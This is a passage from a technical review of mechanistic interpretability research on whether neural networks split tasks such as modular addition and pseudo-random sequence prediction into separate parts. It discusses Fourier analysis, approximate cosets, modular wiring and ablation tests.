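It is less clear how far the finding extends. Gradient descent had to match one fixed image, and a network that draws each half of the skull separately can match it just as well as one that represents the symmetry once. Picbreeder's users instead chose images they liked over many generations, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues suspect the fixed target more than gradient descent itself. In earlier work they cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks than the originals when it was given a Picbreeder image as its target. They leave open whether training on many skulls would make a network represent the symmetry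 once.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. They note that it may now add the same way whatever the objects are, or may simply have seen more examples, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

### Can gradient descent produce the tidier kind?

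Two papers from 2026 follow up this work. One of them, *Are UFOs Real?* by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, adds a second network to training. This network is an autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The main network is penalized when the autoencoder reconstructs its activations badly, which favors activations that follow simple patterns. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave more symmetric neurons than ordinary gradient descent, although the quality depended on the random starting weights.

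They also tested the method on division modulo 97, training on half the table. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best version of the autoencoder penalty reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the penalty reduced the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs never reached 99%. An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some versions, reducing the 98,000 steps to 33,000 in the best case. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from forcing activations into a few dimensions, regardless of which ones.

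The experiment measured how soon the networks generalized but did not check whether they had split the task. They could have split it even though 97 is prime, because dividing nonzero numbers modulo 97 is equivalent to subtraction modulo 96. Since 96 = 3 × 32 and these factors are coprime, that subtraction splits into one modulo 3 and one modulo 32. A vary-one analysis could test whether the networks learned these two parts.

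Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, test whether the internal difference affects how much a network forgets when it is retrained. In their simplest case, a network computes |x|, the absolute value of x. They built one network by hand so that positive and negative inputs pass through the same later weights, and trained another by gradient descent. Then they retrained each network on positive numbers only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back for 20 rounds. The hand-built network stayed nearly correct on negative numbers, because a change to the shared weights affects both halves of the function alike. The network trained by gradient descent got worse on negative numbers much faster.

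The advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps. When the networks were retrained on a sawtooth wave, which does not fit the hand-built structure, the hand-built network forgot more than the trained one.

On the Picbreeder images, the evolved networks again forgot less. Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to these networks, with almost no initial effect on the output, and forgetting increased with every addition. They also trained ordinary networks on the butterfly with an extra penalty for responding differently to mirrored pixels, which reduced later forgetting by 47%. Enforcing the wrong symmetry made forgetting worse. Gradient descent can therefore produce a more useful structure, but this method requires knowing in advance which structure to enforce.

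### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

Shai and colleagues examined how activations vary when the inputs change, while Kumar and colleagues mainly examined how the output varies when the weights change. So a network can look orderly on one test and disorderly on the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention, and treats fractured entangled representations as an example.

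The two examples also differ in structure. The five hidden sources are independent, so a network can keep them separate. The skull's symmetry is a single rule that applies to both halves, and a network that draws each half separately has failed to reuse a mechanism. Dimension counts can't detect this failure, because a network could keep the residue modulo 3 in a separate subspace and still compute it by one mechanism for small numbers and another for large ones.

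Their training data also differ. In the sequences, tracking the sources separately is the most efficient way to predict well, and the data contain a huge variety of combinations. The single image contains a symmetry that the network can ignore without increasing its loss. The results are therefore compatible. Gradient descent may separate independent sources when prediction depends on them, and may fail to unify repeated structure when the loss doesn't reward it. Shai and colleagues describe their work as a reason for optimism about learned representations, but it doesn't answer the objection about reuse.

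A direct comparison would apply both tests to one network. For example, an investigator could change individual weights in the five-source transformer and record whether each change affects the predictions for one source or for all five. Until someone does this, low overlap between subspaces is evidence only about the representation.

### Noise, wiring and the amount of data

A third property is whether separate groups of neurons do separate jobs, which depends on the connections between neurons. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on four unrelated functions at once, each with its own input and output. A perfectly modular solution would contain four groups of neurons with no connections between groups, but ordinary training mixed the four signals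 throughout the network.

This is consistent with the results from transformers, because a network can have a factored representation without modular wiring. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of two signals and another's is their difference. The signals lie along orthogonal directions, so their overlap is 0, but each neuron carries both. Removing either neuron would therefore damage both signals.

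Qian and colleagues found that noise during training can produce modular wiring, but only if more active neurons receive more noise. They added noise to each neuron with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. The wiring stayed mixed when α = 0, which gives every neuron the same amount of noise, but four groups emerged when α was 1 or 2.

Their analysis explains part of the difference. In a network with one hidden layer, noise of strength σ adds an expected squared error of

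σ² Σ W² |h|^α,

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons' outgoing weights W. When α = 0, only the sum of squared weights remains, which is the quantity that weight decay penalizes. Mixing the signals across neurons leaves this sum unchanged, so there is no pressure to separate them. When α is greater than 0, the penalty also depends on which neurons are active. Adding this kind of penalty directly, without any noise, also produced modular wiring. The neuron's nonlinear function matters too: the effect was weaker with functions that level off for large inputs, and multiplicative noise (α = 2) did not produce modules in a linear network.

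Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, acts like noise with α = 2, and switching off 5% of neurons was enough to produce modular wiring. Weight decay did not produce modular wiring, but in the experiments on division modulo 97 it reduced the training needed to generalize from 1.255 million steps to 98,000. It can evidently favour a solution that generalizes without giving each subproblem its own neurons.

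A network also needs a lot of data to learn modular wiring. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, it needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect on that output. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D·mᴰ for D separate functions, where m is the number needed for one function. Their experiments showed the same exponential growth.

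Building the separation into the network avoids this drawback. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only data from the two opposite quarters of a disc where the inputs have the same sign. A network with a separate block for each input was usually about as accurate on the other two quarters as on the training data. A fully connected network was much less accurate there, as was a network that differed from the modular one only in having a fully connected first layer. Separate blocks don't guarantee success, though, since about 2 or 3 of 20 modular networks learned a different function that fits the training quarters equally well.

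The evidence on spare capacity is mixed. Transformers with room to represent the sources jointly still kept them in separate subspaces, but Picbreeder networks with spare neurons lost more of their structure during retraining. A network's size alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it has factored its task.

Gaps in the training data probably make factoring less likely, though none of these experiments tested this. If two sub-tokens never occur together in training, a network that multiplies their separate probabilities will give the missing combination too much probability. It can reduce its training loss by learning the exception, which requires information about both sources at once. Learning this exception will make the network fail if it is tested on the missing combinations.

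### Checklist

The last column shows whether each expectation rests on experiment or on argument. Most of the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks.

| Question about the data or training | If the answer is yes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Are the sources independent once the network has seen the tokens? | Separate subspaces lose no information and are likely in a transformer | Proof and experiment |
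| Are the sources almost independent? | Expect separate subspaces early, and possibly extra dimensions later | Experiment |
| Does a joint representation need many more dimensions than a factored one? | Stronger pressure to factor | Argument; the experiments compared only one pair of sizes, 10 and 242 |
| Are some combinations missing from the training data? | Pressure to learn exceptions that link the parts | Argument |
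| Can the network ignore a repeated structure without increasing its loss? | It may duplicate mechanisms even if every output is right | Experiment on image networks; argument for language models |
| Did training use dropout or noise that grows with activity? | Separate groups of neurons are more likely | Experiment on small networks |
| Was weight decay the only such technique? | Generalization may come sooner, but don't expect modular wiring | Experiment |
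| Does the wiring keep the inputs apart? | Separate computation up to the point where the blocks meet | True by construction; experiment for the benefit on new inputs |
| Are there many parts and few examples? | The network may not find modular wiring even with a suitable penalty | Experiment, supported by an estimate |
| Does the network have much spare capacity? | No firm expectation | Experiments that point in different directions |

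## Finding the parts in a network trained on modular addition

With a list of candidate solutions and some idea of what training favours, an investigator can examine the network itself. For modular addition, the main tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of n values as a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies. McCracken and colleagues applied it to thousands of trained networks, looking for the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They found something looser, so their results are also useful for examining what counts as a part.

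### From activations to frequencies

The transform of a list of values v(0), …, v(n−1) at frequency f is the sum of v(x)·e^(−2πifx/n) over all x. The size of this complex number is the strength of the frequency, and its angle is the phase. The procedure has five steps.

1. Transform each dimension of the embeddings, and each neuron's preactivation, which is its total before the nonlinear function. For the preactivation, hold b fixed while a runs from 0 to n−1, then swap them.
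2. Fit each neuron with one wave in a and one in b at its strongest frequency, cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ), up to scale. Report R², the share of the variance that the fit explains.
3. Group the neurons by frequency into clusters, after dropping dead ones. McCracken and colleagues dropped neurons whose preactivation never reached 0.01.
4. Compute gcd(f,n) for each cluster, which shows whether it can give a true residue.
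5. Replace all the neurons by their fits, run the network on every pair, and see whether its accuracy holds.

The first step uses preactivations because the nonlinear function adds multiples of a neuron's frequency, mainly twice that frequency. When n is even, the doubled frequency shares the divisor 2 with n. A plot made after the nonlinear function can therefore contain such a frequency even if the incoming weights do not.

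Plots of principal components can mislead too. Two components with the same frequency arrange the embeddings in a circle, but two with different frequencies produce a looping figure that looks like a new kind of representation. McCracken and colleagues traced such figures to pairs of ordinary frequencies. In one network trained modulo 91, the first two components both had frequency 35. Since gcd(35, 91) = 7, the 91 numbers fell on only 13 points, with seven numbers at each.

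The fits are good but not perfect. Some neurons in narrow networks have a weaker second frequency, though fewer do as the layers get wider. Single waves fit the first layer well at every depth tested. Fitting the later layers of transformers also requires terms in a + b, such as cos(2πf(a+b)/n).

For the replacement test, McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy when waves replaced their neurons, and a large share of the combinations passed. This shows that the waves are sufficient for that accuracy, but showing that any particular cluster is necessary takes an ablation.

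The fourth step needs some care, because "shares a divisor with n" covers very different cases. For n = 66 = 2 × 3 × 11, the 33 distinct frequencies divide up like this:

| Frequencies | gcd with 66 | What the cluster can give |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33 | Residue modulo 2 |
| 22 | 22 | Residue modulo 3 |
| 11 | 11 | Residue modulo 6 |
| 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 6 | Residue modulo 11 |
| 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 3 | Residue modulo 22 |
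| 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26, 28, 32 | 2 | Residue modulo 33 |
| 1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29, 31 | 1 | The whole answer |

A cluster at frequency 2 does compute a true residue, but this simplifies the task only a little, since the cluster must distinguish half as many answers as one at frequency 1. Of the 33 frequencies, 23 share a divisor greater than 1 with 66, so finding several of them in one network is unsurprising.

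### Clocks and pizzas

The clock and the pizza both describe what happens inside a single cluster. Nanda and colleagues found the clock in 2023, and Zhong and colleagues described the pizza the same year. A pizza adds the two points, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* notes is linear in the embeddings. The sum of two points at angles A and B lies at half of A + B, or directly opposite, so later layers still have to double the angle. Networks learned clocks when their attention was trainable and pizzas when it was constant.

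Zhong and colleagues took this as evidence that networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reanalysed the same architectures in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* and disagree. They found that in both architectures, first-layer neurons fit the sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*, and products appear only deeper in the network. Both use about the same number of frequencies at a given modulus. The dispute is about how a network computes one part, and resolving it would not settle whether that part is a residue.

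### What an approximate coset is

McCracken and colleagues wanted one description for frequencies that divide the modulus and those that don't. For a neuron with frequency 11 and modulus n = 66, adding 6 to the input moves the point exactly once around the circle, so the multiples of 6 from 0 to 60 all land on the same spot. These numbers form a coset. When n = 67, adding 6 falls short of a full circle by 1/67 of a turn, about 5 degrees, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 land next to each other and the neuron responds to them almost equally.

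Let g = gcd(f,n), and let the step size d be the number for which d·(f/g) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n/g. Adding d to a number moves it to the neighbouring position on the circle. An approximate coset around c is the set of numbers from c − k₁d to c + k₂d, in steps of d. For f = 11 and n = 67, the step size is 61, which is equivalent to −6 modulo 67.

The theorem is that if each first-layer neuron follows a single wave, it is active only on an approximate coset containing the right answer, and neurons in later layers are active on combinations of such sets. The abstract algorithm, the aCRT, picks a few random frequencies, assigns each one neurons with different phases, and adds up the neurons' contributions to each possible answer.

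The theorem is weaker than its wording suggests. A cosine is positive on one unbroken half of its circle, and any unbroken arc is an approximate coset. With b fixed so that its wave contributes nothing, a frequency-11 neuron centred on 0 is positive on 33 of the 66 numbers in one case and on 33 of the 67 in the other. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem and that the proof is short because of how they chose the definition. The evidence that neurons follow waves is strong, but saying that they activate on approximate cosets adds nothing to it and isn't further evidence for anything resembling remainders.

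### How many frequencies are enough

The more informative result concerns the number of frequencies. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, all with weight 1, so that the right answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues ask how large m must be for the right answer to beat every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ. Their answer is

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

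A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if the two are close together on all m circles. The proof treats the m fractions f/n as a random point in an m-dimensional cube and estimates the volume of the region where some wrong answer is too close to the right one. The volume for any one wrong answer shrinks exponentially as m grows. The number of wrong answers grows in proportion to n, so m needs to grow only logarithmically with n.

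The network Nanda and colleagues studied used the modulus n = 113 and relied on five frequencies. For this n, setting ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 makes the second term in the numerator zero. The formula then gives 9.45/2.45, or about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough.

The agreement is encouraging, but the formula is imprecise. It requires eight frequencies for a success rate of 99% instead of 50%, and twelve if ρ stays at 0.5 but δ is set to 0.5. The last step of the proof also uses a rough approximation. Without it, the same volume estimate gives about an 89% chance of success with four frequencies. McCracken and colleagues write that it isn't clear which values of ρ and δ describe real networks. The logarithmic growth is the prediction worth testing, and it fitted their networks well for moduli from 3 to 4,999.

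The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. A network with one hidden layer uses all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies (56 for n = 113) if it receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of n entries that are all 0 except for a single 1. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts this to far fewer. Further layers reduce the number a little more, yet the loss falls and the margins grow. McCracken and colleagues suggest that deeper layers repeat the first layer's calculation, like an error-correcting code, but they don't know why the initial drop happens.

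An investigator should therefore check the architecture before interpreting a frequency plot. He and colleagues found all seven frequencies for n = 15 in a network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer. Such a network contains every frequency, so it also contains the ones that give residues.

### A factorization or a redundant code?

The aCRT factors the task in the broad sense. The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is more doubtful, because every part in the theorem supplies information that the others lack, while a circle at a frequency coprime to n already contains the whole answer.

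McCracken and colleagues point out that the theorem, too, gives at most about log n parts. But that count includes repeated prime factors, such as the six 2s in 64, and the theorem can't be used to split 64 at all. If only coprime factors count, no number below 30,030 has more than five. The moduli in their experiments included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors, and one logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies for all of them. That number seems to depend on the size of the modulus, and hardly at all on its factors.

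However, a single circle can solve the task only if the network has almost no noise. With n = 113, the right answer scores higher than its neighbours on the circle by only about 0.0015 of the frequency's weight. With more noise than that, the circle only narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood, and the network needs other circles to pick one member of it. This resembles an intersection of cosets. The network is probably best described as a redundant code whose parts are too weak to work alone.

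Whether a particular network is closer to a redundant code or to true residues is something an ablation can settle. McCracken and colleagues describe one network closely, trained modulo 91 = 7 × 13. Its three main clusters have frequencies 35, 25 and 8. Frequency 35 gives the residue modulo 13, and the other two are coprime to 91. No main cluster gives the residue modulo 7. In the simple model of the scores, with equal weights, removing clusters has these effects:

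| Frequencies left | Margin | Highest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 35, 25, 8 | 0.59 | Off by 44 |
| 25, 8 | 0.03 | Off by 11 |
| 35, 8 | 0.12 | Off by 34 |
| 35, 25 | 0.17 | Off by 18 |
| 35 | 0 | Off by any multiple of 13, all tied with the right answer |

Removing frequency 35 does by far the most damage of any single removal, and in a real network noise could easily hide a margin of 0.03. Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the network depends on the residue modulo 13. If frequency 35 were one part of an exact-remainder solution, removing it would leave only the residue modulo 7, so the errors would be multiples of 7. In this network, most wrong answers should instead be off by 11.

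The paper's ablations can't show which kind of solution the network learned. McCracken and colleagues deleted growing numbers of neurons from each cluster of this one network and recorded the total loss and accuracy, but not which wrong answers it gave. They also multiplied every weight in a cluster by random factors, and the loss stayed stable until typical changes reached about 25%. Either kind of solution could tolerate changes of that size. The most specific finding is that deleting a whole cluster of four "fine-tuning neurons", which mix several multiples of one frequency, hardly affected accuracy.

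Repeating the experiment with errors recorded would take little work. It would help to remove clusters from the fitted version of the network, in which each neuron is a clean wave. With most of the noise gone, narrow leads and ties should both be preserved. The outcome can't be assumed for every task, since some networks trained on number sequences do rely on true residues.

### Why training might ignore divisors

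McCracken and colleagues at first believed, based on early results, that networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. They then noticed that a network often had only one such frequency, alongside others that gave no residue, and that neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike.

Chance alone would produce this pattern. For n = 91, nine of the 45 distinct frequencies share a divisor with the modulus. A network that picked four different frequencies at random would have a 43% chance of picking exactly one of these nine, and a less than 0.1% chance of picking only from these nine. In a much larger test of 100,000 networks trained modulo 91, every frequency appeared about equally often. The same was true for the prime modulus 89.

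However, the networks were less likely to combine some frequencies with their doubles. Frequency 14 was less likely when 7 was present, and 1 and 4 were less likely when 2 was present. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is also fairly close on the circle with double the frequency, so using both circles does little to separate the two answers. This applies whether or not the frequencies share a divisor with 91.

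Margins give one theoretical reason why divisors of n play no role. According to McCracken and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for networks with one hidden layer, the solution with the largest margin uses every frequency. In the simple model, suppose the weights of all the frequencies add up to 1. At any frequency, the cosines over all n possible errors add up to 0. The right answer contributes 1, so the n − 1 wrong answers add up to −1 and average −1/(n−1), whether or not the frequency divides n. The margin is largest when every wrong answer scores this average, and for odd n this happens only if all frequencies have equal weight. For n = 15 the margin is then 15/14, about 1.07, compared with 0.5 for an exact-remainder solution with equal weights on 5, 3 and 6.

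This explains which solution is best by one measure, but training may not reach it. The proof by Morwani and colleagues assumes an unusual penalty on the weights, as noted by He and colleagues, who studied how ordinary training selects frequencies. At the start, each neuron's random weights, which He and colleagues compare to a lottery ticket, contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow at once, but they grow faster if they start larger and if their phases in the two layers are better aligned. As a frequency grows, its growth speeds up, until one frequency dominates the neuron.

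In their later work on general groups, He and colleagues proved that for modular addition, and for any combination of such additions, every frequency pair has the same chance of winning when n is odd. For each neuron and frequency, the network learns three weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The equations for this growth don't depend on gcd(f,n), and the random initial weights have the same distribution for every frequency. The proof covers only one-hot inputs, training on every pair, and the early stage in which the outputs are so small that the neurons hardly affect each other.

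*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a network with any nonzero frequencies and independent random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as its width grows. Even a single frequency shared by all the neurons is enough. A composite modulus n requires a further condition, because some answers are tied if n and all the frequencies have a common divisor greater than 1. A handful of random frequencies will usually avoid this.

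The input format can break the symmetry. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) encoded each number as a cyclic shift of one fixed vector. They showed that a two-layer network starting from tiny weights learns one frequency at a time, in an order set by the strength of each frequency in that vector. If the strongest frequencies share divisors with n, the network will learn residues first. It therefore makes sense to transform the input encoding before transforming the network.

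For one-hot inputs, all strengths are equal except that of frequency n/2, which exists only when n is even. It needs one wave that alternates between +1 and −1, while every other frequency needs a sine and a cosine. By the formula of Marchetti and colleagues, this frequency has an advantage of √2 when the network adds two numbers, and the advantage grows for longer sums. Their theory therefore gives an initial advantage to the residue modulo 2, but to no other residue.

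They also describe how a recurrent network can add a long sequence one number at a time. In the solution they construct, the matrix that carries information from one step to the next splits into separate blocks, one for each frequency, when its rows and columns are put in the right order. An investigator could look for these blocks directly. A two-layer network has to combine all k numbers at once, and their construction for it needs (k+1)·2^(k−1)·n neurons. For n = 15, that is 90 neurons for two numbers and 600 for four.

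### The preference at 66

McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one and four hidden layers on addition modulo 66 and counted how often each frequency appeared. All three architectures, including clocks and pizzas, favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which suggests that the choice of frequency isn't arbitrary. They take this as strong evidence that networks tend to behave like the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

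A preference is plausible because, in multilayer perceptrons, clusters at frequencies 22 and 33 contained far fewer neurons than other clusters, and single waves fitted them better. These clusters only have to distinguish three and two classes, respectively, so a few neurons can do it exactly. Frequency 6, which gives the residue modulo 11, did not reduce the number of neurons in this way, although transformers with trainable attention did learn it.

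A preference for some dividing frequencies is far from an exact-remainder solution. A network could implement such a solution with frequencies 33, 22 and 6, but if it also had a substantial cluster at frequency 5, it could lose any of the three and still rank the right answer first. Counts pooled over many networks can't show whether any one of them had a complete set of residues and nothing else.

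It is also unclear why 66 and 91 differ. The smallest residue for 91 has seven classes, so exact cosets may save too little to matter. The preference at 66 could also come partly from 66 being even, given the special status of frequency 33. Training the same architecture modulo 69 = 3 × 23 and modulo 62 = 2 × 31 would help separate these explanations. So far, the evidence supports a preference for very small residues in some networks, but not a general preference for divisors.

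### Evidence from other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members and can always be undone. Other examples are permutations (the ways of reordering a list) and the rotations and reflections of a polygon. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the multiples of 5 within the numbers modulo 15, and its cosets are shifted copies of it. Tasks based on these other groups offer more possible parts than modular addition does.

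Researchers have disagreed about what networks learn when trained to combine permutations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each group member so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For modular addition, the representations are the frequencies. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues trained networks under the same conditions and found circuits built on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn coset circuits, or approximate ones, on every group.

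A neuron can fit both descriptions. For example, a neuron at frequency 5 modulo 15 follows a single representation and is also constant on cosets. He and colleagues proved that, for any finite group, each neuron in their idealized training settles on one representation (and its mirror image). This result does not determine whether the neuron's activity also follows the cosets of a subgroup.

Marchetti and colleagues calculate that networks learn representations with smaller matrices first, while He and colleagues found that more neurons end up using representations with larger matrices. Both could be true, because the first result concerns the order of learning and the second the number of neurons, and the two groups started from different initial weights.

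*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest report of a remainder-like algorithm. Members of an elementary p-group are lists of residues modulo the same prime p, added entry by entry. The paper identifies the learned algorithm as a multidimensional Chinese remainder theorem, with neurons that activate only on cosets and representations that form a torus, the surface traced by two independent circles.

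In this group, however, single-frequency neurons are necessarily tied to exact cosets. Take the 25 pairs (x, y) of numbers modulo 5. Every wave on these pairs follows some combination such as x + 2y modulo 5, so it takes the same value on all five pairs in a coset. One frequency can't identify the answer, so the network has to combine at least two. Elementary p-groups are therefore useful for testing methods, because some kind of split is guaranteed if the neurons follow single waves. But they provide little evidence about whether a network would use exact cosets when it had an alternative.

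A network could compute x + y and x + 2y instead of x and y and recover the answer equally well, so the parts need not match the coordinates a person would use to write the task.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for subgroups without first working out the algorithm. They trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on modular addition, permutations and the symmetries of polygons. If a network learned a subgroup before the rest of the group, its accuracy on pairs from the subgroup should rise early. Across groups and settings, subgroup accuracy never rose early and instead tracked overall accuracy.

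This result doesn't count against separate parts, because the test would not detect them. Suppose a network trained modulo 15 has learned the sum's residue modulo 3 but not yet its residue modulo 5. Five answers remain equally likely for every pair of inputs, so accuracy is the same inside and outside a subgroup. A more sensitive measure is how often the answer is right modulo 3, even when it is wrong modulo 15.

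Their other test gave a different result. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers on a network's activations, to detect whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. As a control, they trained probes for random subsets of the same size. The probes generally did substantially better on true subgroups, especially in later layers. But the results varied between runs, and the probes performed close to chance in some networks that had learned the task well. For permutations of five items, the probes could detect subgroup membership in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to converge, but not in those that took 20 to 50.

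Fourier analysis suggests that the successful probes may have detected frequencies that separate a subgroup from the other numbers modulo 100. The subgroups tested included the even numbers and the multiples of 5. A wave at frequency 50 separates the even numbers from the odd ones, and waves at frequencies 20 and 40 mark out the multiples of 5. On a circle at a frequency coprime to 100, the members of either subgroup are spread evenly, so a linear probe can't use that circle to pick them out. An unsuccessful probe therefore hints that the network lacks the separating frequencies. Kvinge and colleagues didn't Fourier-transform the activations, so this remains a guess, but anyone with the trained networks could check it.

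## Removing one part at a time

A network that adds correctly modulo 15 always contains the sum's residue modulo 3 in some form, because the answer determines that residue. Finding the residue in the activations therefore can't show that the network computed the answer from it, and later layers may not use it at all. To show that a network uses a component, an investigator has to change the component and see what happens to the output.

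### Three ways to overwrite a component

The part removed can be a group of neurons, an attention head or a subspace. The simplest way to remove it is to set its activations to zero, but they may never be zero in normal use. The network can then fail because later layers receive an unusual input, even if they didn't need the missing information.

Replacing the activations with their mean over many inputs keeps them at a typical level but removes their information about the current input. If the activations lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which is equally far from every residue's point on the circle.

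Activation patching instead inserts the activations that the same component had on a different input. Later layers then receive the kind of value they normally receive, and the prediction is more specific. Suppose a network is adding 7 + 11 modulo 15, and we overwrite the part for residues modulo 3 with its activations from 7 + 12. The original sum has residues 0 modulo 3 and 3 modulo 5, and 7 + 12 has residue 1 modulo 3. If the network has an exact-remainder solution, it should now combine 1 modulo 3 with 3 modulo 5 and answer 13, although the correct answers to the two sums are 3 and 4. In the simple model of the scores, a network with frequencies 1, 2 and 4 never answers 13 after a patch to one of its circles. It still answers 3 if the patch is at frequency 1 or 2, and it answers 4 if the patch is at frequency 4.

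### Scoring each residue separately

If a network loses the residue modulo 3 and keeps the residue modulo 5, its overall accuracy falls to about a third. Many other kinds of damage could have the same effect, so the investigator should reduce each answer modulo 3 and modulo 5 and score the two residues separately. If the network splits the task this way, the damage should be selective, lowering accuracy on the removed part's residue but not on the other.

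Raw percentages aren't comparable between residues, because a random guess is right a third of the time modulo 3 and a fifth of the time modulo 5. One way to put them on the same scale is to calculate, for each residue,

retained accuracy = (accuracy after removal − chance) / (accuracy before removal − chance).

A perfectly selective removal gives 0 for one residue and 1 for the others. The investigator should also remove the other parts in turn, since one residue may fail first under any damage. Removing random components of the same size is a further check.

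### A test case: predicting pseudo-random numbers

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used tests of this kind on transformers that had learned to continue number sequences. The sequences come from linear congruential generators, which programmers use to produce numbers that look random. Each number x leads to the next by the rule

x → (ax + c) mod m.

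The network receives the sequence so far but not the multiplier a or the increment c. The researchers tested it on values of a and c that they had kept out of the training data, so it had to use the earlier numbers in each sequence to predict how it continues.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a first number of 0, the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, and then it repeats. The remainders modulo 4 cycle through 0, 3, 2, 1, even though the sequence itself looks irregular. Each number's remainder modulo 4 depends only on the previous number's remainder, and there are only four possible remainders, so they have to repeat within four steps. In the same way, the remainders modulo 8 repeat every eight steps.

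In binary, the remainder modulo 2ᵏ is the lowest k digits, so lower digits repeat sooner than higher ones. All the test sequences satisfy the conditions of the Hull–Dobell theorem: c and m are coprime, every prime factor of m divides a − 1, and 4 divides a − 1 if it divides m. These conditions guarantee that a sequence visits all m numbers before it repeats, and the lowest k binary digits then repeat after exactly 2ᵏ steps.

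If m has several prime factors, a residue number system extends this idea. It represents a number by its residues modulo the largest power of each prime that divides m. For m = 1800 = 8 × 9 × 25, the number 1234 becomes (2, 1, 9), its residues modulo 8, 9 and 25. By the CRT, these three residues determine the number.

Each residue also follows its own rule. If x has residue R modulo 25, then x = R + 25M for some whole number M, and ax + c = aR + c + 25aM. The last term is divisible by 25, so the next residue is (aR + c) mod 25, which doesn't depend on the residues modulo 8 or 9. A network that tracks the three residues separately has therefore split its task into independent subproblems.

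The digits of a single residue, however, aren't separate parts, because the higher digits depend on carries from the lower ones, as in addition on paper. Tao and colleagues also write each residue in the base of its own prime, so 9 modulo 25 becomes 14 in base 5, and 8 becomes 13. With a = 6 and c = 1, the residue 9 leads to 5, which is 10 in base 5, while 8 leads to 24, which is 44. The first digits were the same but now differ because the second digits produced different carries. A modulus such as 2048 = 2¹¹ has only one distinct prime factor, so the task doesn't split into parts, even though each residue has eleven binary digits.

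### Looking back by powers of two

For the fixed modulus 2048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough to predict the sequence. To predict a number, it attended most strongly to the number 2ᵏ positions earlier, for the largest k that the context allowed. For the 100th number, for example, that was the 36th, 64 positions earlier. The two numbers share their lowest k binary digits, so the network can copy those digits.

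The higher digits also become easier. Applying the generator's rule r times gives

xₜ₊ᵣ = aʳxₜ + c(1 + a + … + aʳ⁻¹) mod m.

Taking every r-th number of the sequence gives another sequence of the same type. When r = 2ᵏ, the lowest k digits are the same in every number of the new sequence, and each higher digit has a period 2ᵏ times shorter than in the original.

Test accuracy rose in a step at each position 2ᵏ, where a longer look-back became possible. The accuracy of individual binary digits jumped at the same positions. To confirm the mechanism, Tao and colleagues let the head attend only to the position with the highest attention score. The network could still copy the lowest k digits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Letting the head attend to the two highest-scoring positions improved the copying, but the network still predicted the higher digits poorly. The network needs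 its weaker attention to several other positions to predict those digits.

The overall accuracy matched the product of the accuracies of the individual digits, both for 2048 and for 7776 = 2⁵ × 3⁵. If eight binary digits are certain and the other three are guesses, the whole number is right one time in eight. This product rule can predict overall accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the network has separate parts. The rule held for 2048, where the higher digits depend on the lower ones, and it will hold for any network that copies some digits and guesses the rest at random, however it does the copying.

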